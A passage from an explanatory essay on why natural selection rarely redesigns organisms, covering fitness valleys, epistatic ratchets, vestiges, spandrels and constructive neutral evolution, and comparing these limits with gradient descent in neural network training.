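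Large populations have another way through. Before the descendants of an individual with mutation A die out, one of them may acquire B. A few individuals have then crossed the valley, and the rest of the population never enters it. Population geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling. If A costs $\delta$, the pair together gives an advantage $s_v$, and B arises with probability $\mu$ per individual per generation, the chance that a given A mutant founds a successful double-mutant line is roughly

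$$p \approx \frac{2\mu s_v}{\delta},$$

as long as $\delta$ is fairly large. In the example above, with a mutation rate of one in a million, $p$ is about one in 100,000. That is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the population grows, and a larger population produces more A mutants.

These formulas give the average wait for a successful crossing, counting only the route on which A comes first. A population of 100 needs about 4 million generations and crosses mainly by drift. A population of 1,000 needs about 100 million generations because it is too large for drift and too small to tunnel often. A population of 100,000 needs about 1 million generations. Ochs and Desai find a similar pattern when a population can either cross a valley or take an immediately helpful mutation that leads to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the dead end.

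Valleys in real molecules may be easier to cross than the two-mutation model suggests, because a molecule has many possible second mutations. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated whole genes for tiny proteins of 16 amino acids, using mutation rates like those of human mitochondrial genes. They measured the depth of a valley as $2Ns$, where $N$ is the population size and $s$ is the fitness lost at the bottom. A 1 per cent loss in a population of 1,000 therefore has a depth of 20. Over about six million years, a gene had a 36 per cent chance of crossing a valley deeper than 9, a 7 per cent chance for one deeper than 18 and a 3 per cent chance for one deeper than 28.

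These numbers are surprisingly high for deep valleys, but they are weaker evidence about redesign than they seem. In the deepest crossings, the second mutation mostly put a similar amino acid back in the same place, so the protein ended up much like the original. The simulated proteins also had to keep folding into the same shape.

The simulations left out sex, which can help or hinder valley crossing. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, point out that recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes, can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals, but can also break up the good combination in the next generation. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, valley crossing is also easier in a population already spread over many genotypes than in one where mutations take over one at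 a time.

### Routes that are open in real proteins

Biologists can now build the intermediate stages of a protein's evolution and test each one. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues did this in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006) for an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Five mutations together make it about 100,000 times more effective against the drug cefotaxime. The mutations could in principle occur in any of $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ orders. The team made all 32 combinations of the five and measured how resistant each one made bacteria to the drug. They counted an order as passable only if every step raised resistance.

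Natural selection could follow only 18 of the 120 orders. Some were much more likely than others, so half of all populations would follow the same two to four orders. The mutation M182T shows why the order matters. It makes no significant difference to the original enzyme. Another mutation, G238S, makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T counteracts the instability and clumping, so adding it after G238S raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre.

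This is good evidence that the need for each step to be beneficial closes most routes, but it doesn't show that lineages get stuck, because the landscape had a single peak. Every combination short of the best one had at least one helpful mutation still available, so a population that kept acquiring them would reach the peak. This is less surprising because the team chose five mutations already known to work well together. Weinreich and colleagues also assumed that mutations take over one at a time. If neutral and double mutations also count as steps, thousands of routes become available, although populations still tend to repeat the same ones.

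Other proteins also have few passable routes. *Epistatic Adaptive Evolution of Human Color Vision* finds that 335 of 5,040 possible orders of mutations (6.65 per cent) were passable for a light-sensitive pigment in the human eye. According to *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017), sign epistasis makes separate populations more likely to evolve alike by closing routes, but it can also make them end up in different places by creating several peaks. Only the second effect can leave a population on a lower peak than it might have reached.

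A population may still be able to get round a valley. The usual picture of hills and valleys has two horizontal dimensions, but a real genotype can change in thousands of directions. Blount and colleagues give this as one reason why the picture is flawed, though useful. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examines all 160,000 combinations of the 20 amino acids at four positions in one protein. Each variant has 76 neighbours one mutation away, compared with four if each position could hold only its old or its new amino acid. Many of the direct routes uphill were blocked, but a protein could often avoid the obstacle by gaining a mutation and losing it again later.

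A new climate, predator or drug can also change the landscape, lowering a peak or turning a valley into a slope. Weinreich and colleagues tested resistance to one antibiotic, but bacteria in hospitals encounter several, and a mutation that does nothing against one may help against another. However, a changing environment has no tendency to open the route to a better design, and may just as easily close it.

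### A receptor that could not easily go back

A lineage's own later changes can also close a route. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, studied a protein that responds to the stress hormone cortisol. They inferred the sequences of two of its ancestors from 60 present-day relatives and made the ancestral proteins in the laboratory. The older one responded to three hormones, while the younger one, from about 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol. The two differed by 37 amino acid changes, seven of which were enough to make the older receptor specific to cortisol.

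When the team undid the seven changes in the younger receptor to restore its old function, it stopped responding to any hormone. Using the protein's structure, they traced the problem to five other changes. One of the original seven had moved a section of the protein, and the five had then adjusted the surrounding parts to fit its new position. With the section back in its old place, some of these parts collided with it and others no longer held it steady. When the team reversed the five changes as well, most of the old function returned.

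Selection could hardly have followed that route. The lineage would have to reverse the five changes first, but reversing them does nothing to restore the old function, and in most combinations it damages the receptor. Thornton told Zimmer (2009) that mutations like these five "burn the bridge that evolution just crossed". Even if the old function became useful again, the lineage would have to go through several harmful or neutral changes before it gained any benefit.

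The bridge here is the direct route. Bridgham and colleagues did not test every combination, and they allow that unknown mutations might open an indirect route, though they expect it to be considerably more complicated. They also say that further research is needed to determine how far the result applies to other proteins. Reversal was much less obstructed in a related receptor from molluscs, which has lost its sensitivity to hormones and is always switched on. *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch* reports that undoing the three changes that had caused this shift did not restore the receptor's response to oestrogen, but undoing one more did.

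Interactions between mutations (epistasis) can open routes as well as close them. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* examines a different part of an ancient steroid receptor, the part that attaches to DNA, and concludes that epistasis helped new functions evolve there. The mutation M182T shows how this can happen, since it becomes useful only because of an earlier mutation.

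The cortisol receptor is strong evidence of contingency, since the changes open to the lineage depended on those it had already undergone, but it isn't evidence of a bad design. Nobody has shown that the older receptor would work better in a modern animal, and if selection did favour a response to all three hormones, a different structure might evolve to provide that response.

### Parts that much else depends on

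The five changes in the receptor are a small example of developmental entrenchment. A part becomes entrenched when later parts come to rely on it, so that changing it does more and more damage. Suppose a change to a part has an independent 90 per cent chance of leaving each process that relies on it intact. Then 90 per cent of changes are safe if one process relies on the part, about 12 per cent if 20 do, and about 0.5 per cent if 50 do. Real processes aren't independent in this way, but the direction of the effect is the same.

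Early events in an embryo usually affect much of its later development. Jacob notes that the embryos of related mammals are remarkably alike at first and diverge gradually. Dawkins uses the same reasoning for the retina: mutations could in principle turn it round, but the upheaval in the embryo would make the intermediate forms much worse than the existing eye. This is only a rough rule, however. Across vertebrates as a whole, the very first stages vary a good deal, and embryos look most alike somewhat later, when the basic body plan is forming.

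The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate three-letter stretches of DNA into amino acids, is deeply entrenched and nearly the same in bacteria and people. A mutation that changed one of the rules would alter a large share of a cell's proteins at once. Yet some lineages have changed the code. In human mitochondria, which have their own DNA, one of the usual stop signals codes for an amino acid. Mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so the change could affect far fewer of them.

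Entrenchment can also loosen. Dawkins argues that when a gene has one good effect and one bad one, selection can favour other genes that separate the two or reduce the harm. This is possible because the link between the effects is a product of development, which also evolves.

Gene duplication loosens this constraint more abruptly. Sometimes a copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. Because one copy can keep doing the old job, the other can accumulate mutations that would otherwise have been fatal, and occasionally it ends up with a new use. Proteins can also arise from scratch. Geneticists have found genes in yeast, flies and humans that arose from DNA that had not coded for any protein. Before these discoveries, Jacob thought that most new proteins must have arisen through duplication because the chance of a working protein forming from scratch was "practically zero",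 which was too pessimistic. Even when evolution begins a protein afresh, it adds that protein to a cell that already works and whose other parts stay in place.

### Mutations that come too late

A lineage can miss a better design even when no fitness valley lies in the way. Dawkins suggests that this may be why bats fly with flaps of skin while birds fly with feathers. Feathers might have been better for bats, and the ancestors of bats might have been able to evolve them through a series of steps that were all improvements. But if the mutations for skin flaps happened to appear sooner, the lineage would have had reasonably good skin wings by the time the first feather mutation appeared, and a rudimentary feather is little use to an animal that can already fly. Dawkins prefers this explanation to the view that each kind of wing suits its owner best, and to the view that feathers would be better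 for both but bats never had the right mutations.

Dawkins calls this example fanciful, and it is not evidence about whether feathers would suit bats. But it shows how a difference in how often mutations arise can have a permanent result. If skin-flap mutations arise 50 times as often as feather mutations, and both are equally likely to spread, skin flaps will get started first in 50 lineages out of 51. This can happen even if no law of development forbids feathers, which is why he describes the supply of mutations as "a quantitative constraint, not an absolute barrier".

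Breeding provides some evidence of how often the supply of variation runs out. Artificial selection almost always works, whatever the species or trait. Cattle breeders have selected successfully for milk, beef, size, disease resistance and a lack of horns. Dawkins mentions a notorious exception. Dairy farmers would gain enormously from cows that bore mostly female calves, but every attempt to breed them had failed, apparently because the necessary variation did not exist. Almost all of the successes in cattle, however, involve more or less of something that cattle already had, so they are little evidence of how often a mutation begins a different kind of structure.

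### The case for well-made animals

The zoologist A. J. Cain thought that biologists were much too ready to explain animals' features by their history. Dawkins treats him as the representative adaptationist because of his 1964 paper on the perfection of animals. Cain argued that even very old features, such as the five-fingered limb, persist because they are useful, not because animals cannot lose them. He also argued that if one group of animals looks more primitive than another, its primitiveness must suit some less specialised way of life.

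Cain could cite traits that had been wrongly dismissed as unimportant. People had confidently said that it could not matter to a snail whether its shell had one band or two, but Cain and his colleagues later found selection acting on the bands. An "ornament" on a tiny millipede turned out to be central to how the animal lives. Cain also pointed to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve forms so similar that specialists mistake them for close relatives. Convergence should be rare if lineages could only patch up what they had inherited.

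Dawkins acknowledges that his jet engine analogy would lead one to expect animals to be ridiculous heaps of improvisation, which is hard to reconcile with the sight of a cheetah hunting. He suspects that part of the explanation is that lineages escape from low peaks more often than the simple argument implies. He asks for research on how they do it, and the calculations on valley crossing address that question.

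Cain's examples are stronger evidence against the claim that a structure is useless than against the claim that it is contingent, because a limb can be useful and still have five fingers for historical reasons. Convergent structures are also usually more alike in what they do than in how they are built, as with the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates.

### A tendency with exceptions

None of the four premises is absolute. New variants keep arising, and some of them are large changes. Populations occasionally get past harmful stages by drift or tunnelling. Selection has no foresight, but a changing environment or a spare gene can partly substitute for it. Even the most entrenched parts sometimes change. The argument therefore supports a tendency, which is stronger when the valley is deep, when a better design needs several changes at once and when many other parts depend on the old one. With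 enough of these obstacles, the expected wait for a better design can exceed the lineage's age, and "cannot" is then a fair description in practice.

We also can't use this argument to identify badly designed structures. It explains why a lineage on a low peak would stay there, but a lineage on the highest peak would stay for the same reasons. So we can't tell whether a better design exists just because the current one has lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

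## Vestiges, by-products and needless dependence in organisms

A structure can outlast its use, arise without ever having one, or become necessary without ever having improved the organism. Biologists' names for such structures mostly describe how they arose, but people often mistake the names for judgments about what the structures do now.

A *vestige* is a structure that has lost the use that selection built it for. A *by-product*, or spandrel, arose as a side effect of something else, and selection never favoured it for its own effect. A *scaffold* is a structure that an organism needs to reach its final state but not afterwards. A structure can fit any of these definitions and still be useful today.

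### A vestige with a new use

*Tyrannosaurus* had arms too short to reach its mouth. A label at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that they might have helped the animal get up after lying down. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) don't doubt that it used its arms for something, but a minor use doesn't explain why the arms shrank from the longer ones its ancestors had. They think this was probably a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. The arms were a vestige if they could no longer do what longer arms had done, even if they helped the animal stand up.

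A penguin's wing evolved for flight and can no longer be used for it, but selection has reshaped it into a good flipper. Calling it a vestige would be odd, so it seems best to keep the word for structures that selection has not reshaped for a new use.

### By-products put to work

The great dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches, which leave a tapering triangular space wherever two of them meet at a right angle. These spaces are by-products of setting a dome on arches, but each holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, which fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. Gould and Lewontin called the spaces spandrels and argued that biologists often make the same mistake about organisms. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (Gould, 1997) extends the term to by-products in general. One example is the umbilicus,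 a space left in the middle of a coiled snail shell, which some snails use as a brood chamber.

One way to recognise a by-product is to look for the same structure in animals that can't use it. Many clams have a pattern of chevrons in their shells. In one flattened species, *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent windows, and algae that live inside the clam grow beneath them. Gould and Lewontin, following the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, point out that the same pattern appears as colour in clams that live buried in mud, and in others where a thick outer layer of shell hides it. The windows' usefulness to *C. cardissa* therefore can't explain why so many other clams have chevrons.

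Darwin used the same reasoning about the sutures, or gaps, between the skull bones of young mammals. Sutures let the head change shape during birth, and some people had praised them as a beautiful adaptation for this. Darwin replied that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, also have sutures. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, took up his example because biology had no word for such a feature. They proposed *exaptation* for any feature that now helps its bearers but that selection did not build for its current role, whether it started as a by-product or as an adaptation for something else. Sutures also let the skull grow, so they could be either, but in both cases they are an exaptation for birth.

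A structure can change function several times. Gould and Vrba describe, without endorsing, a scenario in which feathers first kept an animal warm, then helped it catch insects with its arms, and later helped it fly. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings to shade shallow water, which helps it see fish. Gould and Vrba wrote that a feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Since 1996, palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, though most are relatives of birds rather than direct ancestors.

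Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that the word confuses more than it clarifies. In penguins, for example, selection modified existing wings, and a change of use doesn't need a new term. The objection is reasonable for penguins, since most adaptations began as something else. The word is more useful for a structure that has acquired a use without being modified for it, such as the heron's wing, which looks no different from the wings of related species that don't use their wings to hunt.

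### Structures needed only on the way

The left laryngeal nerve loops round the ductus arteriosus, a temporary vessel that the fetus depends on. A fetus gets its oxygen from the placenta, and the ductus lets most of the blood leaving the right side of the heart bypass the lungs. It normally closes within a few days of birth and becomes a band of fibrous tissue. Someone who had dissected only adults would find a cord that carries no blood and have no way of guessing that the body had once depended on it.

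The wings of queen ants are a less clear case. Dawkins notes that in many species, a queen uses her wings for one mating flight, then bites or breaks them off before going underground. The wings are an ordinary adaptation for flight, but like a scaffold, they get her to the next stage of life and have no use there. Their removal suggests that keeping them underground would be a disadvantage. A temporary structure without such a disadvantage might persist after it stopped being useful.

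### Has a useless structure just not been studied enough?

Gould and Lewontin's broader criticism was that biologists divide an organism into traits and propose a use for each. When one explanation fails, they argued, biologists propose another and rarely consider that the trait might have no use.

They illustrated this with a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy, and their own mates, much less in the later trials. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most fiercely while a rival could still father the young. But the males might have recognised the dummy from an earlier trial. Barash could have checked this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid,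 but he did not. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. The researchers suggested that eastern bluebirds have fewer replacement mates available, which let both results fit the theory.

Dawkins replies that people who expected a use have often been right. Karl von Frisch refused to believe that flowers were coloured for no reason, and went on to show, contrary to the leading authority of the day, that honeybees see colour. The bands on Cain's snails and the millipede's "ornament" also turned out to have uses. Intuition is also a poor guide to which differences are too small to matter. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a mutation with an advantage of one in a thousand could spread through a typical population in a few thousand generations.

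These cases are a good reason to distrust claims that a structure is useless because no one has thought of a use for it. They don't show how often such claims are wrong, because the discovery of a use is more likely to be published than a fruitless search for one. Dawkins himself says that von Frisch's success is no evidence for adaptationism in general, and that each question needs its own investigation. He and Lewontin agree that a biologist can test whether a structure has a particular use, but that it is much harder to test whether it has no use at all, since there is always another use to try.

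### What removes a useless structure

A structure usually costs something to build and maintain, so selection favours individuals that do without it once it has no use. But selection is only effective if the cost is large enough compared with genetic drift. If $c$ is the fraction of fitness that the structure costs, the rough condition is

$$c > \frac{1}{N_e}.$$

Here $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. It is usually well below the actual number of individuals. Gould and Lewontin describe the same limit, writing that drift commonly fixes harmful variants when the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is about one or less.

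Suppose a structure lowers fitness by one part in a million. In an effective population of 10,000, the formula for a new mutant's chance of taking over gives a mutation that removes the structure a chance only 1 per cent higher than that of a mutation with no effect on fitness, so selection makes practically no difference. In an effective population of 100 million, the chance is 200 times that of a mutation with no effect. Even then, an advantage this small takes about nine million generations to bring a variant from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Bacteria can go through that many generations in a few thousand years, but elephants would need a few hundred million years.

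Organisms with larger populations seem to have fewer unnecessary parts. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, note that bacteria and archaea, which often have the largest effective populations, tend to have streamlined molecular machines. This fits the drift limit, although bacteria differ from animals in many other ways.

Useless structures can also decay without selection. Selection removes mutations that break a gene only while the gene matters. After that, the mutations do no harm and can spread by drift. Humans carry the broken remains of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C. An ancestor that got plenty of the vitamin from its food could lose the working gene safely, but the remains have stayed for tens of millions of years. Deleting them would save a cell from copying a few thousand of its three billion DNA letters,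 a benefit probably too small for selection to favor when the human effective population has been roughly 10,000 for much of our past.

Some useless features persist because they are linked to useful ones. An insect's excretory tubes can be yellow, although no animal sees them inside its body. Dawkins quotes Lewontin's explanation that the colour is a by-product of the chemistry that makes the insect's red eye pigment. A mutation that removed the yellow by disrupting that chemistry could also damage the eyes. Selection can sometimes break such a link, but the pressure to do so is weak if the useless feature barely reduces fitness.

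### How an unnecessary part becomes necessary

A useless part may also stay because the rest of the system comes to depend on it. In a 1999 paper, Arlin Stoltzfus named one way this can happen "constructive neutral evolution". "Constructive" means the system gains parts or connections, and "neutral" means the changes spread by drift rather than because they are beneficial. Some may even be slightly harmful.

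The process begins with spare capacity, such as a second copy of a gene or a protein that happens to stick to another one. At first, the organism could lose the extra part without harm. But while the part is there, it compensates for mutations elsewhere in the system that would otherwise be harmful. Mutations that break things are much more common than mutations that repair them, so one of these harmless breakages eventually spreads by drift. The organism then needs the extra part, and selection removes any mutation that would get rid of it. Each further breakage would also have to be repaired before the organism could do without the part again, so biologists compare the process to a ratchet.

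Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues illustrate needless dependence with a clock whose central gear runs on a battery and drives the gears for the hands. Someone adds another gear with its own power supply, and the clock keeps time exactly as before. Then the central gear's battery fails, and the new gear drives everything. Removing the new gear would now stop the clock, even though adding it did not improve the clock's timekeeping.

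This neutral account reverses the order of events in a more familiar one, in which damage comes first and selection then favours a repair. Kinetoplastids, a group of single-celled organisms that includes the parasite behind sleeping sickness, are a disputed case. Many of their mitochondrial genes have missing or extra letters, and an elaborate system corrects the RNA copies before the cell uses them to make ordinary proteins. Selection may have built this editing system to fix existing errors, or the machinery may have come first and allowed errors to accumulate harmlessly until the cell couldn't do without it. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues favour the neutral account but acknowledge that most proposed examples are still speculative and that the theory is largely verbal, with little mathematics to test.

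### A proton pump with an extra protein

The best way to test such a story is to rebuild the ancestor. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, did this for a pump that cells use to make some of their compartments acidic. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins that turns in the membrane and carries protons across. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, the ring contains two kinds of protein, one copy of Vma16 and several of Vma3. In fungi, a third kind, Vma11, takes the place of one copy of Vma3, and the pump fails without it. (The team gave the ring six proteins, but Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues put the number at ten.)

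Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that was duplicated at least 800 million years ago. The team inferred the ancestral protein's sequence from 139 related modern proteins, made the gene and put it into yeast cells that lacked parts of their own ring. Yeast without a working pump can't grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride, so the team used growth to test whether the ring worked. The ancestral protein could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancestral version of Vma16, it formed a simpler ring that restored growth in yeast lacking all three modern proteins.

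After the duplication, the proteins changed in which neighbours they could attach to. The team fixed the proteins to one side or the other of Vma16 and checked whether the ring still worked. The ancestor worked on both sides, but early Vma3 worked on only one side and early Vma11 only on the other, so a complete ring needed both proteins. A single mutation on each branch was enough to reproduce most of this change. V15F stopped the ancestral protein from doing Vma3's job, and M22I left it much worse at Vma11's.

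Deleting Vma11 from modern yeast disables the pump, but the extra protein seems never to have made the pump better. A part can be necessary without ever having improved anything, so a neural network's failure after a component is ablated does not show that the component improved the network.

Specialisation may still have brought some benefit, as Finnigan and colleagues allow, although they found no evidence of a new function. V15F made the ancestral protein better at Vma11's job as well as unable to do Vma3's. Growth on a dish is also a coarse measure, because yeast live in enormous populations, where selection can act on differences far too small to notice in the laboratory. Other lineages have produced a similar split between duplicated copies at least eight times, according to *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*. We'd expect this either if a few common mutations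 are enough to cause the split or if the split is useful.

### Proteins that can no longer live alone

Joseph Thornton, whose laboratory worked on the pump and the cortisol receptor, later studied steroid hormone receptors that work in pairs with Georg Hochberg and others, and they found a more general version of the ratchet. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* reports that the reconstructed ancestral proteins worked the same in pairs as they would have alone, yet the pairing has lasted 450 million years.

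The explanation depends on how proteins fold. A protein usually folds with its hydrophobic amino acids, which mix poorly with water, on the inside. If a mutation puts a hydrophobic amino acid on the surface of an unpaired protein, the protein may fold badly or clump with others, so selection removes the mutation. When two proteins pair up, the surfaces where they touch are shielded from water. The same mutation does no harm there, so such mutations accumulate. If the pair then separated, the hydrophobic patches would be exposed, and each protein would be worse off than its ancestor was before pairing began.

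The team also examined hundreds of other paired proteins and found that most had joins too hydrophobic for the partners to separate safely. This is good evidence that the ratchet is common, but it doesn't show how many of the pairs began without a benefit, because useful pairs accumulate hydrophobic amino acids in the same way. The phrase "useless complexity" can also mislead, because the receptors now need to pair to stay stable. Pairing is therefore no longer useless in the sense used here, even if the receptors would have worked just as well had it never evolved.

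Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, seems to have evolved through both neutral and beneficial steps. Its ancestors first formed pairs, and Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues report that this step may have been neutral. The pairs then joined into groups of four, which immediately improved the protein's function because each of the four parts can influence how tightly the others bind oxygen. Cortez Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry facilitated the evolution of heterospecificity and high-order stoichiometry*, found that a single hydrophobic substitution was enough to make the ancestral pairs assemble into fours. A mutation that makes proteins stick together can thus bring a benefit or none, and experiments on the ancestral proteins are needed to tell which.

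## Whether gradient descent shares the limits of selection

Natural selection can rarely redesign an organism from scratch because it can act only on existing variants, every intermediate stage has to compete, selection has no foresight, and an organism's parts depend on one another. Gradient descent has no foresight either, and a network's parts also come to depend on one another. But gradient descent rarely runs out of possible changes, and training can continue after a network temporarily gets worse.

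### Two equations for gradual change

The geneticist Russell Lande worked out an equation for how a population's average traits change in one generation. It looks much like the rule for gradient descent:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L, \qquad\qquad \Delta\bar{z} = G\beta.$$

On the left, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights in one training step, and $\eta$ and $\nabla L$ are the learning rate and the slopes of the loss, as before. In Lande's equation, $\bar{z}$ is a list of average traits, such as leg length and body weight, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is their change in one generation. The selection gradient, $\beta$, has one number for each trait, which measures how steeply fitness rises as that trait's average increases. $\beta$ points in the direction of steepest ascent on the fitness landscape (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*), just as $-\nabla L$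 points in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply.

The table $G$ describes the population's heritable variation. Its entry $G_{ii}$ is the variance of trait $i$, and $G_{ij}$ is the covariance of traits $i$ and $j$, which measures how far the genes that increase one also tend to increase the other. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If selection favours an increase in the first with a slope of 0.1 and does not act on the second, the first increases by 0.1 and the second by 0.08. If selection instead favours more of the first and less of the second, with slopes of 0.1 and −0.1, they change by only 0.02 and −0.02, and with a covariance of 1 they would not change.

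So $G$ can slow a population down and turn it away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest, as *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* explains in a study of red deer. In a direction with no heritable variation, selection can do nothing until new mutations arise. (Lande's equation is itself a simplification. It suits traits that depend on many genes and vary smoothly, such as height.)

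Gradient descent uses a single number, the learning rate $\eta$, where Lande's equation uses the matrix $G$, so each weight changes in proportion to its own slope. Many networks are trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that also adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its slopes. Neither method requires a mutation before a weight can change.

However, a network's outputs are a better counterpart to an animal's traits than its weights are. Let $f$ be the list of a network's outputs on various inputs, and let $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. A small training step then changes the outputs by about

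$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, JJ^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_f L,$$

where $\nabla_f L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each output. The table $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ now takes the place of $G$. Outputs that depend on the same weights tend to change together, as traits do when they depend on the same genes. Training can therefore change how a network responds to inputs that never counted towards the loss, which is one way for it to acquire by-products.

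### Training a network by mutation

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) show in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that a simple form of mutation and selection approximates gradient descent. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight in a network and compares the loss before and after, without calculating the gradient. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by $\Delta L$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-k\Delta L}$, where $k$ sets how strict the selection is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

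When the mutations are small, the weights move on average as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of

$$\eta = \frac{k\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation to one weight. Each individual run also has random noise on top of this movement. If selection is so strict that no increase in loss is ever acceptable, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Engineers sometimes limit the step length in ordinary training too, a practice known as gradient clipping.

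Whitelam and colleagues checked the mathematics on small networks that learned a sine wave. In one test, they used a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases, and rejected any mutation that increased the loss. The average of 100 mutating networks was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With less strict selection, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still followed it. The average no longer matches gradient descent when the mutations are too large.

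This result applies to a single network that mutates repeatedly, so it leaves out much of biological evolution, including populations, competition between individuals and sexual reproduction. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

If small random mutations lead the same way as gradient descent on average, calculating the slope cannot be enough to free training from dead ends. Its main benefit is speed. In a network with a billion weights, randomly mutating each weight with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the network about 32,000$\sigma$. Under the strictest selection, the average progress downhill is only about 0.4$\sigma$ per attempt, so nearly all the movement is sideways. Gradient descent avoids this because none of its movement is random once it has the slopes.

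### Finding something to change

A mutation that helps only in combination with another may disappear before the other arises. Gradient descent more easily develops two parts that depend on each other, because it changes all the weights at once and random initial weights usually contain weak versions of both.

Take a tiny network whose output is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, and whose output should be 1. Its loss is

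$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2.$$

Neither weight is useful if the other is zero. But if both start at 0.01, each gives the other a small slope, and they grow together. With a learning rate of 0.1, both pass 0.9 after about 55 steps. If both start at exactly zero, neither has a slope, so they stay at zero. This is one reason engineers start with random weights.

Changing both parts at once removes the wait for a second mutation, but it doesn't let training cross the equivalent of a fitness valley. If small amounts of both parts raised the loss and only large amounts lowered it, the gradient would lead training back to where it started.

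An early lead can still decide the outcome. Suppose the tiny network has two such pairs of weights and adds their products, so either pair could produce the right answer alone. Both weights in the first pair start at 0.02, and both in the second start at 0.01. All four weights grow at the same relative rate, so the first pair's weights stay twice as large as the second's. When the total reaches 1, the first pair contributes 0.8 and the second 0.2. With starting values of 0.1 and 0.01, the split would be about 99 to 1. Once the two pairs together give the right answer, the loss is zero, so the weaker pair stops growing.

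This resembles Dawkins's suggestion that feathers came too late for bats because bats already had skin wings. The split in the network is contingent, because different initial weights would have produced a different one. The loss is zero for any split that adds up to 1, so by that measure the split isn't suboptimal.

### Getting worse before getting better

Evolution can only pass through intermediate forms that survive and reproduce. This can lengthen the route, just as changing HEAD to TAIL one letter at a time takes an extra step if every stage has to be an English word. Gradient descent has no such requirement, because training continues from a half-trained network even if the last step increased its loss.

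The loss often rises briefly during training. Each step uses a sample of the data, so it can help with that sample while making the network worse overall. A step can also be too long. Near the bottom of a simple valley with curvature $a$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the bottom by $1-\eta a$. With a curvature of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is −1.5. The network lands on the other side, 1.5 times as far from the bottom, and its loss is 2.25 times as high, so it can't settle in a valley that narrow at that learning rate. If the learning rate falls to 0.01, the factor becomes 0.75 and the network moves steadily towards the bottom.

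Large steps and noisy samples therefore help training avoid small or narrow traps, but they don't get it over a long, high ridge, because nothing keeps the network moving in the same direction while its loss rises. Researchers don't yet know how often large networks meet such ridges.

Mode connectivity is one reason to think that they are less common than the picture of hills and valleys suggests. Two separately trained networks show mode connectivity when a path joins them on which every point is a complete set of weights with low loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues with the first observations. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connects pairs of networks that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. Accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent along the path between them.

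These paths usually bend. If one simply mixes the weights of two networks, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the mixture usually performs badly. The height of the barrier on the straight line between them is

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big(t\theta_A+(1-t)\theta_B\big)-tL(\theta_A)-(1-t)L(\theta_B)\Big],$$

where $t$ is the share of the first network in the mixture. A barrier of zero means that no mixture does worse than one would expect from the two networks' own losses.

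Much of the barrier can come from the two networks having similar units in a different order. Suppose the first unit of one network responds to edges and its second unit to colours, while the other network has them the other way round. Both networks work, but in their average, each unit responds half to edges and half to colours. A layer of 512 units has more than $10^{1166}$ possible orders, and which one a network ends up with is contingent, but they all compute the same function if the connections move with the units.

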